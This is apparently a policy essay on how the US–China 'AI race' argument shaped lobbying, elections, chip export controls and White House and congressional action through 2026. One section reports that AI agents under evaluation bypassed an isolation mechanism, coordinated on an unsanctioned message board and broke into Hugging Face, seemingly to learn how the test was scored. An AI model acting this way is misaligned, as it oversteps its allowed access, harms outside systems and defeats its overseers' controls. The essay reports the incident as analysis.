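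In March 2025 the leading AI companies answered a White House request for comments on what became the AI Action Plan. OpenAI's reply mentioned China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count, and linked every proposal to it. In a passage quoted by Abiri, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". That date matches China's published goal and does not depend on any forecast of AGI. OpenAI asked for faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI, freedom to train on copyrighted works and relief from a "patchwork" of state laws. In return, it offered a voluntary partnership with the federal government. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI also argued that copyright restrictions would damage American prospects in the AGI race.

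Google and Anthropic replied to the same request. Google described a "global AI competition" and asked for a federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic wrote of strengthening American dominance, but asked the government to build "robust capabilities to rapidly assess any powerful AI system", keep strict controls on chip exports to China, and remove barriers to rapid deployment. It also warned that an energy shortage could force American developers to move abroad. The companies agreed that America had to stay ahead but asked for different policies, either because of what each company sells or because of what its leaders believe about the dangers of AI.

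The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran Facebook and television advertisements in 2025 about the AI race with China. Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, argued that a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead". In the same year Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Supporters warned that the United States would lose the race without the moratorium, but Congress did not enact it.

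### Leading the Future and the 2026 elections

The AI industry's largest political campaign began in August 2025, when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future. It is a network of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give the money to candidates. It promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". In practice, it sought light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the industry's spending as an attempt to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. AI companies and a few executives and investors gave such groups more than $180 million before the midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The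 total includes money from Anthropic, which backs Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards.

The two networks fought hardest over a seat in the House of Representatives. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-authored the state's RAISE Act on AI safety, ran in a Democratic primary in June 2026. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores thought the spending had drawn more attention to AI as an issue.

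In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million of the roughly $100 million it had at its launch.

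Some reports of the industry's defeat combine AI with cryptocurrency, which spent more than twice as much. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted nine losses for the two industries in the first twelve competitive races with a result. Her later article, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, attributes $170 million of the combined $250 million to crypto, and Stan puts AI's share at $79 million across 68 seats. White also explains that a super PAC's success rate means little because crypto groups gave money to many candidates who were certain to win, which rewards loyal politicians and improves the groups' record. Leading the Future's preference for safe seats looks similar.

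The public record is also incomplete. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising an analysis by The Intercept, reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which one watchdog says breaks disclosure rules. It is harder to see what the money bought, but the visible results concern regulation and data centres. Candidates who won with the industry's help owe it a favour on those subjects, but that gives them little reason to fear China more.

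### The case against the race argument

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts that AI raises real national security problems and asks whether deregulation would solve them. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view that every month of extra speed does more for security than any reduction in risk from oversight. A government that adopts this view plans to win first and write rules later. Abiri argues that this makes sense only if speed produces a lasting lead, regulation slows companies down a great deal, and a faster country is a safer one.

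Abiri disputes that the lead would last, citing figures that show the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrinking from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months. If rivals catch up within months, a country that gives up safety rules gains only a brief advantage. This is a good answer to Zuckerberg's 2018 argument and to the campaign against SB 1047, but a weaker one to Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of a few months would be decisive once AI systems take over AI research. Past gaps closed while people were still doing most of that research, so they are not conclusive evidence of what would happen after that. Abiri responds to the long-run case by arguing that haste is most dangerous with AGI, where countries would be "racing to be the first to push a button we cannot un-push".

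On whether regulation slows companies down, Abiri cites companies that say good internal rules speed up their work, and environmental standards, which he credits with helping to create Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD. This evidence comes largely from older industries, and the effect must depend on the rule. A duty to publish test results might take a few engineers a week, while a licence that takes six months to obtain could make a company fall behind the frontier. His argument about safety is stronger. Deregulated models can help with disinformation and cyberattacks now, and with biological weapons later, and a rival can use or steal them. A country that releases unsafe models quickly may therefore help arm its adversary.

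Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who warned about race rhetoric with Stephen Cave in 2018, disputes a different part of the argument. In his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he argues that China has not entered a race with the United States towards a decisive advantage. He thinks the belief that it has is dangerous because a country that believes it is in a race will act accordingly, and its rival may then start racing too. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) does, however, quote him as finding it plausible that AI could at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely.

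In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI, found that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent, that its leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and that there was no sign of a large state project to build it. They argued that American companies were racing each other to AGI and using "the spectre of Chinese AGI" as justification. An incident Samm Sacks described to Transformer suggests how the claim that China is racing could become true. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the opening line of the American AI Action Plan, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

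Transformer's history of the race narrative draws on research that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote with Transformer's editor, so the two accounts are not independent. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe a Chinese government taking meaningful steps on safety, but Abiri sees Beijing making its own version of the Regulation Sacrifice. In its July 2023 rules on generative AI, China dropped a plan to license every service in advance, which helped Chinese companies. But the final rules kept security assessments, algorithm registration and strict limits on content, so this is a mild example of the Regulation Sacrifice.

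### Sincere belief and real Chinese ambitions

A speaker with a commercial interest can still be sincere, and some of these speakers worried about advanced AI before they had anything to sell. StationLM's podcast summary *Sam Altman's Big Little Lies* quotes Altman writing in early 2015, months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence might kill everyone simply because it "doesn't care about us much either way". The fear he described was of the technology itself and did not involve China. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Amodei warned in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". By 2025 he had taken nearly the opposite position and was urging America to win.

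The record is therefore evidence of an early, sincere belief that powerful AI was coming. The claim that America must beat China to it appeared later, often alongside a request for money or a change in the rules. But Chinese companies built much better models after China set its 2030 goal, so someone who followed the evidence honestly might have become more worried about China over the same years.

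*Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, a review of academic and policy writing by He and Heeks, found that state actors and policy commentators largely drove the narrative because they saw AI as key to military strength and ideological competition. Many of them had no AI products to sell. Companies repeated the idea and paid to spread it, but parts of the government already wanted to hear it.

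China is also ambitious in AI. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in 2018 to take "the high ground" in core AI technologies, and in April 2025 he called AI a strategic technology. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, agrees with critics that American companies focus too narrowly on AGI, but argues that China has not played down AGI. Brookings finds that Chinese developers talk about AGI less than American ones do. The exceptions include leaders of two of China's most important AI companies, the founder of DeepSeek and the chief executive of Alibaba. Amadori and colleagues cite a report that Alibaba had made AGI its main objective.

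These findings are compatible with those of Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke if one distinguishes Chinese companies from the state. A company can pursue AGI while the government spends its money on spreading AI to factories and hospitals. The distinction matters for threat perception because a secret state programme, like the one Altman described in 2017, would be far more alarming than a few ambitious firms. But the distinction could disappear quickly if the Chinese government decided to back those firms. Most of this evidence predates the proofs and break-ins by AI systems in the second half of 2026, which may have changed Chinese officials' views.

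In June 2026 OpenAI reported that people in China had used its models in apparently covert campaigns to influence the American debate about AI. Rosen (2026) presented this as Chinese interference in the dispute over data centres. The report gave some support to Kelly, who had made a similar accusation some months earlier. It also helped OpenAI, which needs data centres and now had a reason to connect its opponents with Beijing. Even if the operations were real, they may not have persuaded anyone. Americans had plenty of their own reasons to oppose data centres, including electricity prices.

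### Companies that gain if AGI is far away

A laboratory raising money has a reason to prefer forecasts that AGI is near, but Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, has a strong financial reason to prefer slower ones. It loses sales when Washington restricts exports to China. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the analyst Paul Triolo puts the cost of the controls to chipmakers and their suppliers at hundreds of billions of dollars. Selling advanced chips to China looks reckless if AGI will arrive in two years and give its owner lasting dominance. But if AI will spread slowly for decades, it may be better to have Chinese developers depend on American chips than to push them to build their own. Nvidia has called export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

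Like Nvidia, the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, has resisted tighter export controls. Phenomenal World (2025) partly attributes the weakening consensus behind the controls to American technology firms that could no longer increase their profits under the controls and looked for customers abroad. Investment firms with stakes in many AI start-ups can also benefit if officials treat AI as ordinary software, because that weakens the argument for safety laws. One White House adviser who dismisses claims that AGI is imminent came from one such firm, Andreessen Horowitz, although this does not show that he held the view for the firm's benefit.

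An official who ignores everyone with money at stake would have to ignore most of the people who say AGI is far away, as well as most of those who say it is near. In the debate over chip exports, Anthropic cites China as a reason to withhold chips, while Nvidia cites it as a reason to sell them.

### How to tell interest from belief

An official can ask how much more likely a speaker would be to make a claim if they believed it than if they did not. In an invented example, an official starts out 50 per cent confident that a chief executive really expects AGI soon. An executive who believed this would say so publicly in 90 per cent of cases, and one who did not would still say it in 80 per cent, because investors like to hear it. Hearing the claim should therefore raise the official's confidence only to 53 per cent. If the executive instead asks for a costly restriction on the company, which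 50 per cent of believers but only 5 per cent of non-believers would do, the official's confidence should rise to 91 per cent. The example shows why an official can learn more from one costly act than from years of speeches. It concerns only whether the executive is sincere, not whether the forecast is correct.

**Do companies' claims about China change with the bill at stake?** OpenAI linked China to every proposal it made in 2025. This may mean that it found the argument convenient, but a company that truly thought the race would decide everything would do the same. A change of position is more informative. Zuckerberg courted Beijing in 2016, then warned the Senate about Chinese companies in 2018, when Congress was considering regulating Facebook. In an August 2026 essay, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he noted the importance of actions that "slow geopolitical rivals". His view of China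 became more negative as his prospects there faded, which fits self-interest well but also fits disillusionment.

Anthropic's remarks about DeepSeek show how hard it can be to separate a company's honest assessment from its lobbying. In May 2025 Jack Clark said that DeepSeek's abilities had been exaggerated and that it was not a threat, though it might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited computing power. A company that only wanted to frighten officials would have said that China was about to overtake America. But Clark's more modest claim was also the best argument for the chip controls Anthropic wanted, because it implied that they were working.

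**Does the policy go against the speaker's interests?** Export controls are a poor test for Anthropic because it does not sell chips, and the controls hold back its Chinese competitors. Safety rules are a better test because they would bind Anthropic itself, and the company gave heavily to a network that supports them. Large companies can bear the cost of compliance more easily than small ones, though, so Anthropic's support may still be partly self-interested. Brockman's position is harder to interpret. He was among the biggest donors to a network that wants light regulation, but in November 2026 he joined Altman in proposing limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. He may have changed his mind, or he may object to rules written by state legislators and prefer ones the industry designs.

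A private claim that AGI is near is better evidence of sincerity than a public one only if the listener has nothing to give the speaker. Days before Trump's inauguration, Altman told him in a 25-minute call that the industry would achieve AGI during his term, according to The Japan Times (2025). Altman was then preparing an announcement that would put OpenAI at the centre of the administration's AI plans, so the call was closer to a sales pitch than a private admission. Anthropic told investors that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Those investors had money to offer, and the claim was about beating other companies, not China.

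Internal messages are better evidence of what people at AI companies believe, because they aren't written to persuade officials. StationLM's summary quotes OpenAI correspondence predicting "an AGI dictatorship" under whoever builds AGI first. If the quotation is accurate, at least one person at OpenAI took the idea of a decisive advantage seriously in private, though the message does not mention China.

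There is good evidence that companies sincerely believe AGI is near, fair evidence that they believe getting there first is valuable, and weaker evidence that they believe China is close to winning. The claim about China matters most for hostility towards a rival, and it is also the one that intelligence agencies can best check for themselves.

### What the companies asked governments to do

Most of the requests on record would have been useful to the companies even if AGI never arrived:

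| Speaker | What China was a reason for | Does the argument need AGI to be near? |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2017 | billions in public funding for OpenAI | partly |
| Zuckerberg, 2018 | room to develop features such as facial recognition, and no break-up of Facebook | no |
| Andreessen Horowitz, 2024 | defeat of SB 1047 | no |
| OpenAI, 2025 | data centres, copyright, government use of AI, relief from state laws | no, but it adds urgency |
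| Anthropic, 2025 | chip controls, government testing, energy | no, but it adds urgency |
| American Edge Project, 2025 | no patchwork of state laws | no |
| Nvidia | freedom to export chips | no, and a near date weakens it |
| Leading the Future, 2025–26 | one light national rulebook | no |

Most of these speakers wanted the United States to build faster with fewer restrictions. Anthropic also wanted to slow China down by denying it chips. None of them asked for sabotage, a cyberattack or a strike on a rival. Zuckerberg's phrase about slowing rivals could cover such measures, but nothing suggests he meant them.

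The absence of requests for covert action against competitors is only moderate evidence that companies don't want it, because a company that did would hardly say so in a public comment to the White House. But the companies' interests also suggest that they don't want it. American AI depends on advanced chips made in Taiwan, and Triolo warns that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against the island. A war there would cut off the companies' supply of chips. China could also retaliate for an attack on its data centres by attacking American ones, which the companies own or rent.

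The companies cannot control what officials do with their arguments. OpenAI's submission, as quoted in The Wire China, warned that without its proposals "America loses, as does the success of democratic AI." OpenAI used this warning to argue for more data centres and access to copyrighted books. An official who takes it literally will put a very high value on L, the loss if the rival succeeds, and may use that value when weighing options no company lobbied for. Triolo thinks uncertainty about who is close to AGI could lead either government to consider cyber or physical attacks on the other's data centres.

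## What governments did after hearing the claims

Officials could ignore the companies' requests or go further than any company had asked, so their decisions are better evidence of what they believed. If officials changed policy after hearing a claim that AGI was near, the claim may have persuaded them. But other events at about the same time may have influenced them instead, so the reliability of a before-and-after comparison depends on how thoroughly other causes were investigated. The details of a decision can help identify its cause, because a measure designed to slow a rival's AGI project would look different from one designed to slow its missile programme.

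### Chip controls under Biden

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department required companies to get a licence before selling advanced AI chips, or much of the equipment for making them, to China, and it planned to refuse most applications. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, so the excitement that followed cannot have caused the controls. President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had set out the thinking behind them in a September speech to the Special Competitive Studies Project. He said that the United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but that it now needed "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

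The dates do not rule out that AGI claims had an influence, because some people in Washington took the idea seriously long before ChatGPT. Jason Matheny, who went from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to the White House, had founded CSET, whose researchers studied how much China's chip industry depended on foreign machines. Graham Webster, a scholar of Chinese technology policy at Stanford, interviewed former officials for a 2025 article in *Wired*. He reported that key officials had expected AI to bring major military and economic advantages, and that some had thought AGI or self-improving AI might be near. The former officials were recalling this almost three years later, when it was flattering to have foreseen the AI boom, but their accounts still make it hard to argue that AGI played no part.

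The 2022 rule seems to have had more than one purpose. It covered chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second and that had a computing power score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the length of each operation in bits. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training large AI models, performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gave it a score of 4,992. The threshold was therefore just low enough to cover the chip that a laboratory pursuing AGI would have wanted.

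But the rule also restricted supplies for supercomputers that could perform 100 quadrillion double-precision operations a second. Double precision, which uses 64 bits for each number, is useful for simulating a nuclear explosion or the flight of a missile but mostly unnecessary for training a language model. The Commerce Department justified the rule by citing weapons of mass destruction, faster military decisions and human rights abuses.

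Concern about AGI was at most one of several causes of the first controls. A government that expected no AGI for fifty years could have adopted them too. Washington had already restricted sales to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei since 2019 and had pressed the Dutch government to keep the most advanced chip-making machines out of China. China had also tested a hypersonic weapon in 2021.

Claims that AGI was near probably mattered more to the later US export controls. In October 2023 the Commerce Department stopped using data-exchange speed to decide which chips to restrict, because Nvidia had slowed that feature to make a version of its chip it could sell to China. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration limited chip exports to most of the world and introduced the first controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The controls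 on weights applied to unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which few if any models had reached. They would do little to slow missile design, but they make sense for a government that thinks the next generation of AI will be worth stealing.

Around that time, senior officials believed much of the claim that AGI was near and applied it to the rivalry with China. Sullivan told Axios in January 2025 that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe and whether America or China prevailed. Axios also reported that month that the administration had intended every move it made on AI to keep China from winning. Ben Buchanan, the White House AI adviser, told Ezra Klein that AGI would bring profound economic, military and intelligence capabilities, and that American leadership was fundamental to national security.

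"Every move" is an exaggeration, though. In 2023 Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. His officials discussed AI risks with Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024, and that November he and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Officials summing up their record at the end of an administration also have a reason to present scattered policies as a single plan.

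Urgency rose under Biden, mainly over China's AI programme. The administration tried to slow that programme with export controls, and there is no public sign that it considered sabotage. Chinese leaders could still see the controls as hostile. Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, described the 2022 policy towards much of China's technology industry as "strangling with an intent to kill". In December 2024, a day after another round of US controls, China banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, metals used in making chips.

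Trump's decisions in 2025 are evidence against a simple link between AGI claims and export controls. The claims became much better known in Washington that year, yet Trump revoked the January framework in May, and in December he agreed to let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. His advisers had heard the same forecasts as Biden's but seem to have been more receptive to Nvidia's case for exports.

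### The commission that wanted an AGI Manhattan Project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a more explicit claim about AGI and had far less effect. Congress created the commission in 2000 to study how economic ties with China affect American security. Congressional leaders appoint its 12 members, and it can only advise. In November 2024 its top recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It defined AGI as systems that match or exceed people in all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Many people would call such systems superintelligence.

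The commission proposed two ways to speed up the project. Congress would let the executive branch sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give the project's supplies a DX rating, the highest priority in American defence procurement. Suppliers have to fill DX orders before lower-rated ones, so the project's chips could take precedence over parts for most weapons. The commission was asking the government to accept possible delays to those weapons, which makes its recommendation better evidence of urgency than a speech about winning.

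The commission's evidence about China was much weaker. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner and adviser to Palantir's chief executive, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI and that the countries that first exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. But the journalist Garrison Lovely, who examined the report when it came out, found no evidence in it of such a race. The commission could point to heavy Chinese investment in AI and Beijing's goal of leading the world by 2030, but neither implies a state project to build AGI. Later research on China's policy advisers and official plans did not find such a project.

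The recommendation came five months after *Situational Awareness*, which predicted that the US government would eventually take charge of building superintelligence. The essay may have influenced the commissioners, but the timing is weak evidence of that because comparisons between AI and the atomic bomb were already common in Washington.

Some of the strongest criticism of the commission's plan came from people who also wanted America to stay ahead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that China would notice a project of this size and might sabotage it before it could succeed. Schmidt and Wang had both urged Washington to compete harder with China, but they thought an open bid for superintelligence would frighten a rival that could still act to stop it. If they were right, the plan would have made an attack on American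 laboratories more likely.

Congress did not create the project. The closest equivalent is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched a year later and likewise compared to the Manhattan Project. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the energy secretary is to combine the national laboratories' researchers, supercomputers and data into one research system. The system includes a "closed-loop" platform, in which AI helps choose experiments and learns from their results. The goal is to speed up science, which existing AI can already assist.

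The commission's influence on Genesis is doubtful, because the Energy Department had announced a very similar plan for AI and science in July 2024, four months before the recommendation. In the defence act for 2026, Congress only told the Pentagon to set up a committee to study AGI. The commission's 2025 report turned to the race in quantum technology and called for a "Quantum First" goal for 2030. Helberg joined the State Department, where he took charge of the Pax Silica supply-chain initiative.

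The attempt to turn AGI claims into policy that named AGI most clearly failed. Its supporters wanted the government to speed up the country's own AI programme. Officials did this with faster permits and more computing power, but they explained these decisions as competition over AI in general. Private companies were also spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, so many in Congress may have seen no need for the government to pay for a race that was already under way.

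### The summer before the warning

In 2026 officials had a real incident to react to as well as forecasts. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August METR, an independent evaluator, reported in its *Brief independent investigation* that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board although they were supposed to be isolated from one another, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

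OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". According to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026), the company disclosed in August that the model had bypassed an internal mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. The attack gave officials a reason to worry about AI systems that does not depend on any prediction about AGI.

The White House had begun to act before the break-in. Its 2 June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, rejected "overly burdensome regulation" but acknowledged that advanced AI introduced new national security considerations. It set up a voluntary framework for developers of frontier models. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* explains that the National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and the government's cybersecurity agency were to develop a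 secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier models. The NSA would use it to evaluate new models, and companies could ask in advance whether a model they were working on was likely to qualify.

*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that by 5 August the White House was working with companies on further safety measures, which it kept secret. Lawmakers criticised its strategy as "ad-hoc". So the executive branch and some members of Congress were already concerned about the safety of American AI systems a month before the warning that made the subject front-page news.

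### Coxon's warning and Congress

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, wrote on X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon had resigned after four months to raise the alarm and had given up equity in the company, which suggests sincerity. Several current employees publicly agreed. One of them, Samuel Marks, wrote that human extinction "could happen in the next few years".

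Coxon's post made a short-timeline claim but did not describe a race. It blamed the technology and the people building it, and did not present China as a threat. Solender reported that within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, proposed a select committee with members from both parties. Others promoted bills they had already written. Some House Democrats later asked the speaker, Mike Johnson, to delay the coming recess until Congress had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026).

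It is unclear how much of this reaction Coxon caused. The break-in had been public for weeks without a similar reaction, while the September rush began within days of the post, which suggests that the warning was the immediate cause. However, Congress is usually away from Washington in August, and 8 September was the day after Labor Day, when American politics resumes. Lawmakers were also eight weeks from an election. Some of the apparent response to Coxon may have been a delayed response to the summer's incidents, which members had had little chance to discuss.

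Lawmakers gave the incidents more weight when explaining their own actions. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to Senate leaders demanding a vote on their bill for a federal programme to evaluate AI systems. In the letter, quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they argued that "rogue AI agent swarms" hacking into public websites and systems had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger. The senators had introduced the bill in September 2025, long before either the break-in or the warning, so both events helped it mainly by drawing attention to it.

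A warning in May 2023 offers a rough comparison. Altman, Amodei and hundreds of others signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Congress held hearings, and two months later the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven companies, but no federal safety law followed. The signatories were more prominent than Coxon, but there had been no break-in, and Congress reacted more slowly and with less alarm than it did to Coxon's post. The July 2026 break-in came without a comparable warning, and over the following weeks the visible reaction was mostly in the executive branch. The most plausible explanation is that the incidents made lawmakers ready to believe a warning and Coxon's post gave them a reason to speak at once. AI was also much more capable and more widely used in 2026 than in 2023, which could explain part of the difference.

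Dating the proposals helps to separate new policy from old policy with a new audience:

| Measure | When it began | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill on evaluating AI | September 2025 | AI companies |
| "Kill switch" bill by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran | before the warning | AI companies |
| Voluntary framework with NSA testing | June 2026 | AI companies |
| Secret safety measures agreed with companies | by 5 August 2026 | AI companies |
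| Select committee on AI | after the warning | AI policy in general |
| Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence | after the warning | AI companies, with talks abroad |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | AI companies |
| Super Intelligence Force | 4 October 2026 | American leadership and domestic policy |

*The warning is Coxon's post of 8 September 2026. The kill switch is a means for people to shut an AI system down.*

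Almost all the measures in the table concern how Americans build AI. None would damage or disable Chinese systems, and most of the measures aimed at companies began before Coxon's post.

### The proposed ban on superintelligence

The most drastic new proposal came from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. According to Roll Call, their bill would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity. It would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Some existing models may already meet parts of this definition, depending on how regulators define "deception" and "help". The bill would pause development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence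 had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it.

Sanders and Casar seem to expect superintelligence about as soon as the commission did, and both proposals would greatly enlarge the government's role. But the commission feared that China would get the technology first, while Sanders feared that it would cause a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic, no matter who built it.

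The bill relies on diplomacy to deal with countries that refuse to join a ban. The new department would work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, opposed a compulsory pause at home without such an agreement. The bill does not propose attacking foreign projects if talks fail, though Fearon pointed out in his criticism of AGI Calvinball that someone who believed any superintelligence would kill everyone could conclude that a government should do so.

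The proposal also had an electoral purpose. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, reports that progressives saw it as a priority for potential Democratic presidential candidates as well as for Congress, and quotes Sanders saying that candidates had to start talking about it. This makes the bill weaker evidence that Congress was about to act, though it doesn't mean Sanders's fear was insincere.

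Congress was slower to act than the speeches suggested. House leaders had scheduled only a data-centre bill before a six-week recess, and a few lawmakers dismissed the warning outright. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that, a week after Coxon's post, members had reached no consensus and Trump still opposed regulation. On the day of the White House accord, Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Many Democrats were already describing AI as work for 2027, when they hoped to control at least one chamber.

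### AI at the Trump–Xi meeting

Xi made a state visit to Washington in the week that Sanders and Casar published their bill. On 14 September the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fears of catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda. The fears had not begun with Coxon. On 2 September Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, had called for the two leaders to reach an "enforceable, verifiable" deal to end reckless competition.

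Senator Bernie Sanders urged Trump to work with Xi on limits, including a ban on superintelligence. Ro Khanna called for "basic inspections and safety standards". He was by then the senior Democrat on the House committee that examines competition with the Chinese Communist Party, which had held the June 2025 hearing on AI and China. In bargaining theory, private information about strength is one cause of war, and inspections would address it by letting each side check how advanced the other's AI was. They would be hard to design, since both governments would worry about revealing secrets.

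Trump responded to the same events by talking about a race. At the United Nations that week, he said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that America was leading China "by a lot". He was introducing "superintelligence" as a new name for AI in general, so he did not necessarily believe that AGI would give the winner a decisive advantage.

A week before the visit, Trump had also cited China as a reason not to limit AI. In the post in which he called AI doom a "hoax", he wrote that Xi had announced that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way. Khanna, by contrast, saw China's programme as a reason to negotiate limits. Neither suggested attacking it. If Trump sincerely believed that America was far ahead, he would also have had little reason to do so.

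Whatever the two presidents told each other in private, the agreement that Trump presented the following week was with American companies.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September the heads of Nvidia, Google, Meta and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Elon Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Under the accord, companies should have internal controls that track dangerous abilities, check whether models meet safety requirements and stop models from launching cyberattacks. A dedicated team should run the controls, an external auditor should test them, and an independent committee of the board should oversee the arrangement.

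The emphasis on cyberattacks and on controls that work fits the Hugging Face break-in at least as well as it fits Coxon's warning. Deutscher points out that OpenAI already had a mechanism for isolating its model in July, and the model got past it. An external audit might have found the weakness. A forecast of extinction by 2030 seems to call for something stronger, such as a limit on the next model's capabilities, which the accord does not impose.

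The voluntary accord that Trump and major AI executives signed can't be enforced in court, and the companies already had several of its measures in place. Trump called it "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance presented it as an example of the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The executive order that Trump signed the same day changed the official name of AI but put no new safety duties on developers.

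The accord is therefore weak evidence that the warnings changed Trump's mind. It resembles the voluntary commitments that Biden obtained in 2023, and it gave the White House something to show the public while Congress considered compulsory rules. The industry also had reasons to sign. Associated Press' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that in mid-September technology leaders were urgently warning about AI and asking for regulation while Washington did little. A voluntary agreement was an easy way for both sides to respond, even for a president who thought the danger was exaggerated.

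On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), its stated purpose is to keep America in the lead, protect Americans' interests and improve their lives. The task force will consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, and it reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff.

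The Super Intelligence Force's membership also suggests a domestic focus. Besides the Pentagon's chief technology officer, it includes the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who deals with competition and consumer protection, and the head of the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as members. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes Clayton's new role as leading broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy.

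Clayton's two jobs could still affect how the White House sees China. NSPM-11, Trump's June memorandum, had told the intelligence agencies to prioritize information about foreign AI. Clayton oversees that work and now also advises the president on how fast American companies should move. An intelligence report on whether a Chinese laboratory was close to superintelligence would quickly inform AI policy, so the arrangement could either correct an exaggerated fear of China or spread one.

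In September and October, the White House showed some urgency about safety and more about staying ahead. It asked companies to police themselves, and it set up a group to promote American leadership. Congress directed its urgency mainly at the companies.

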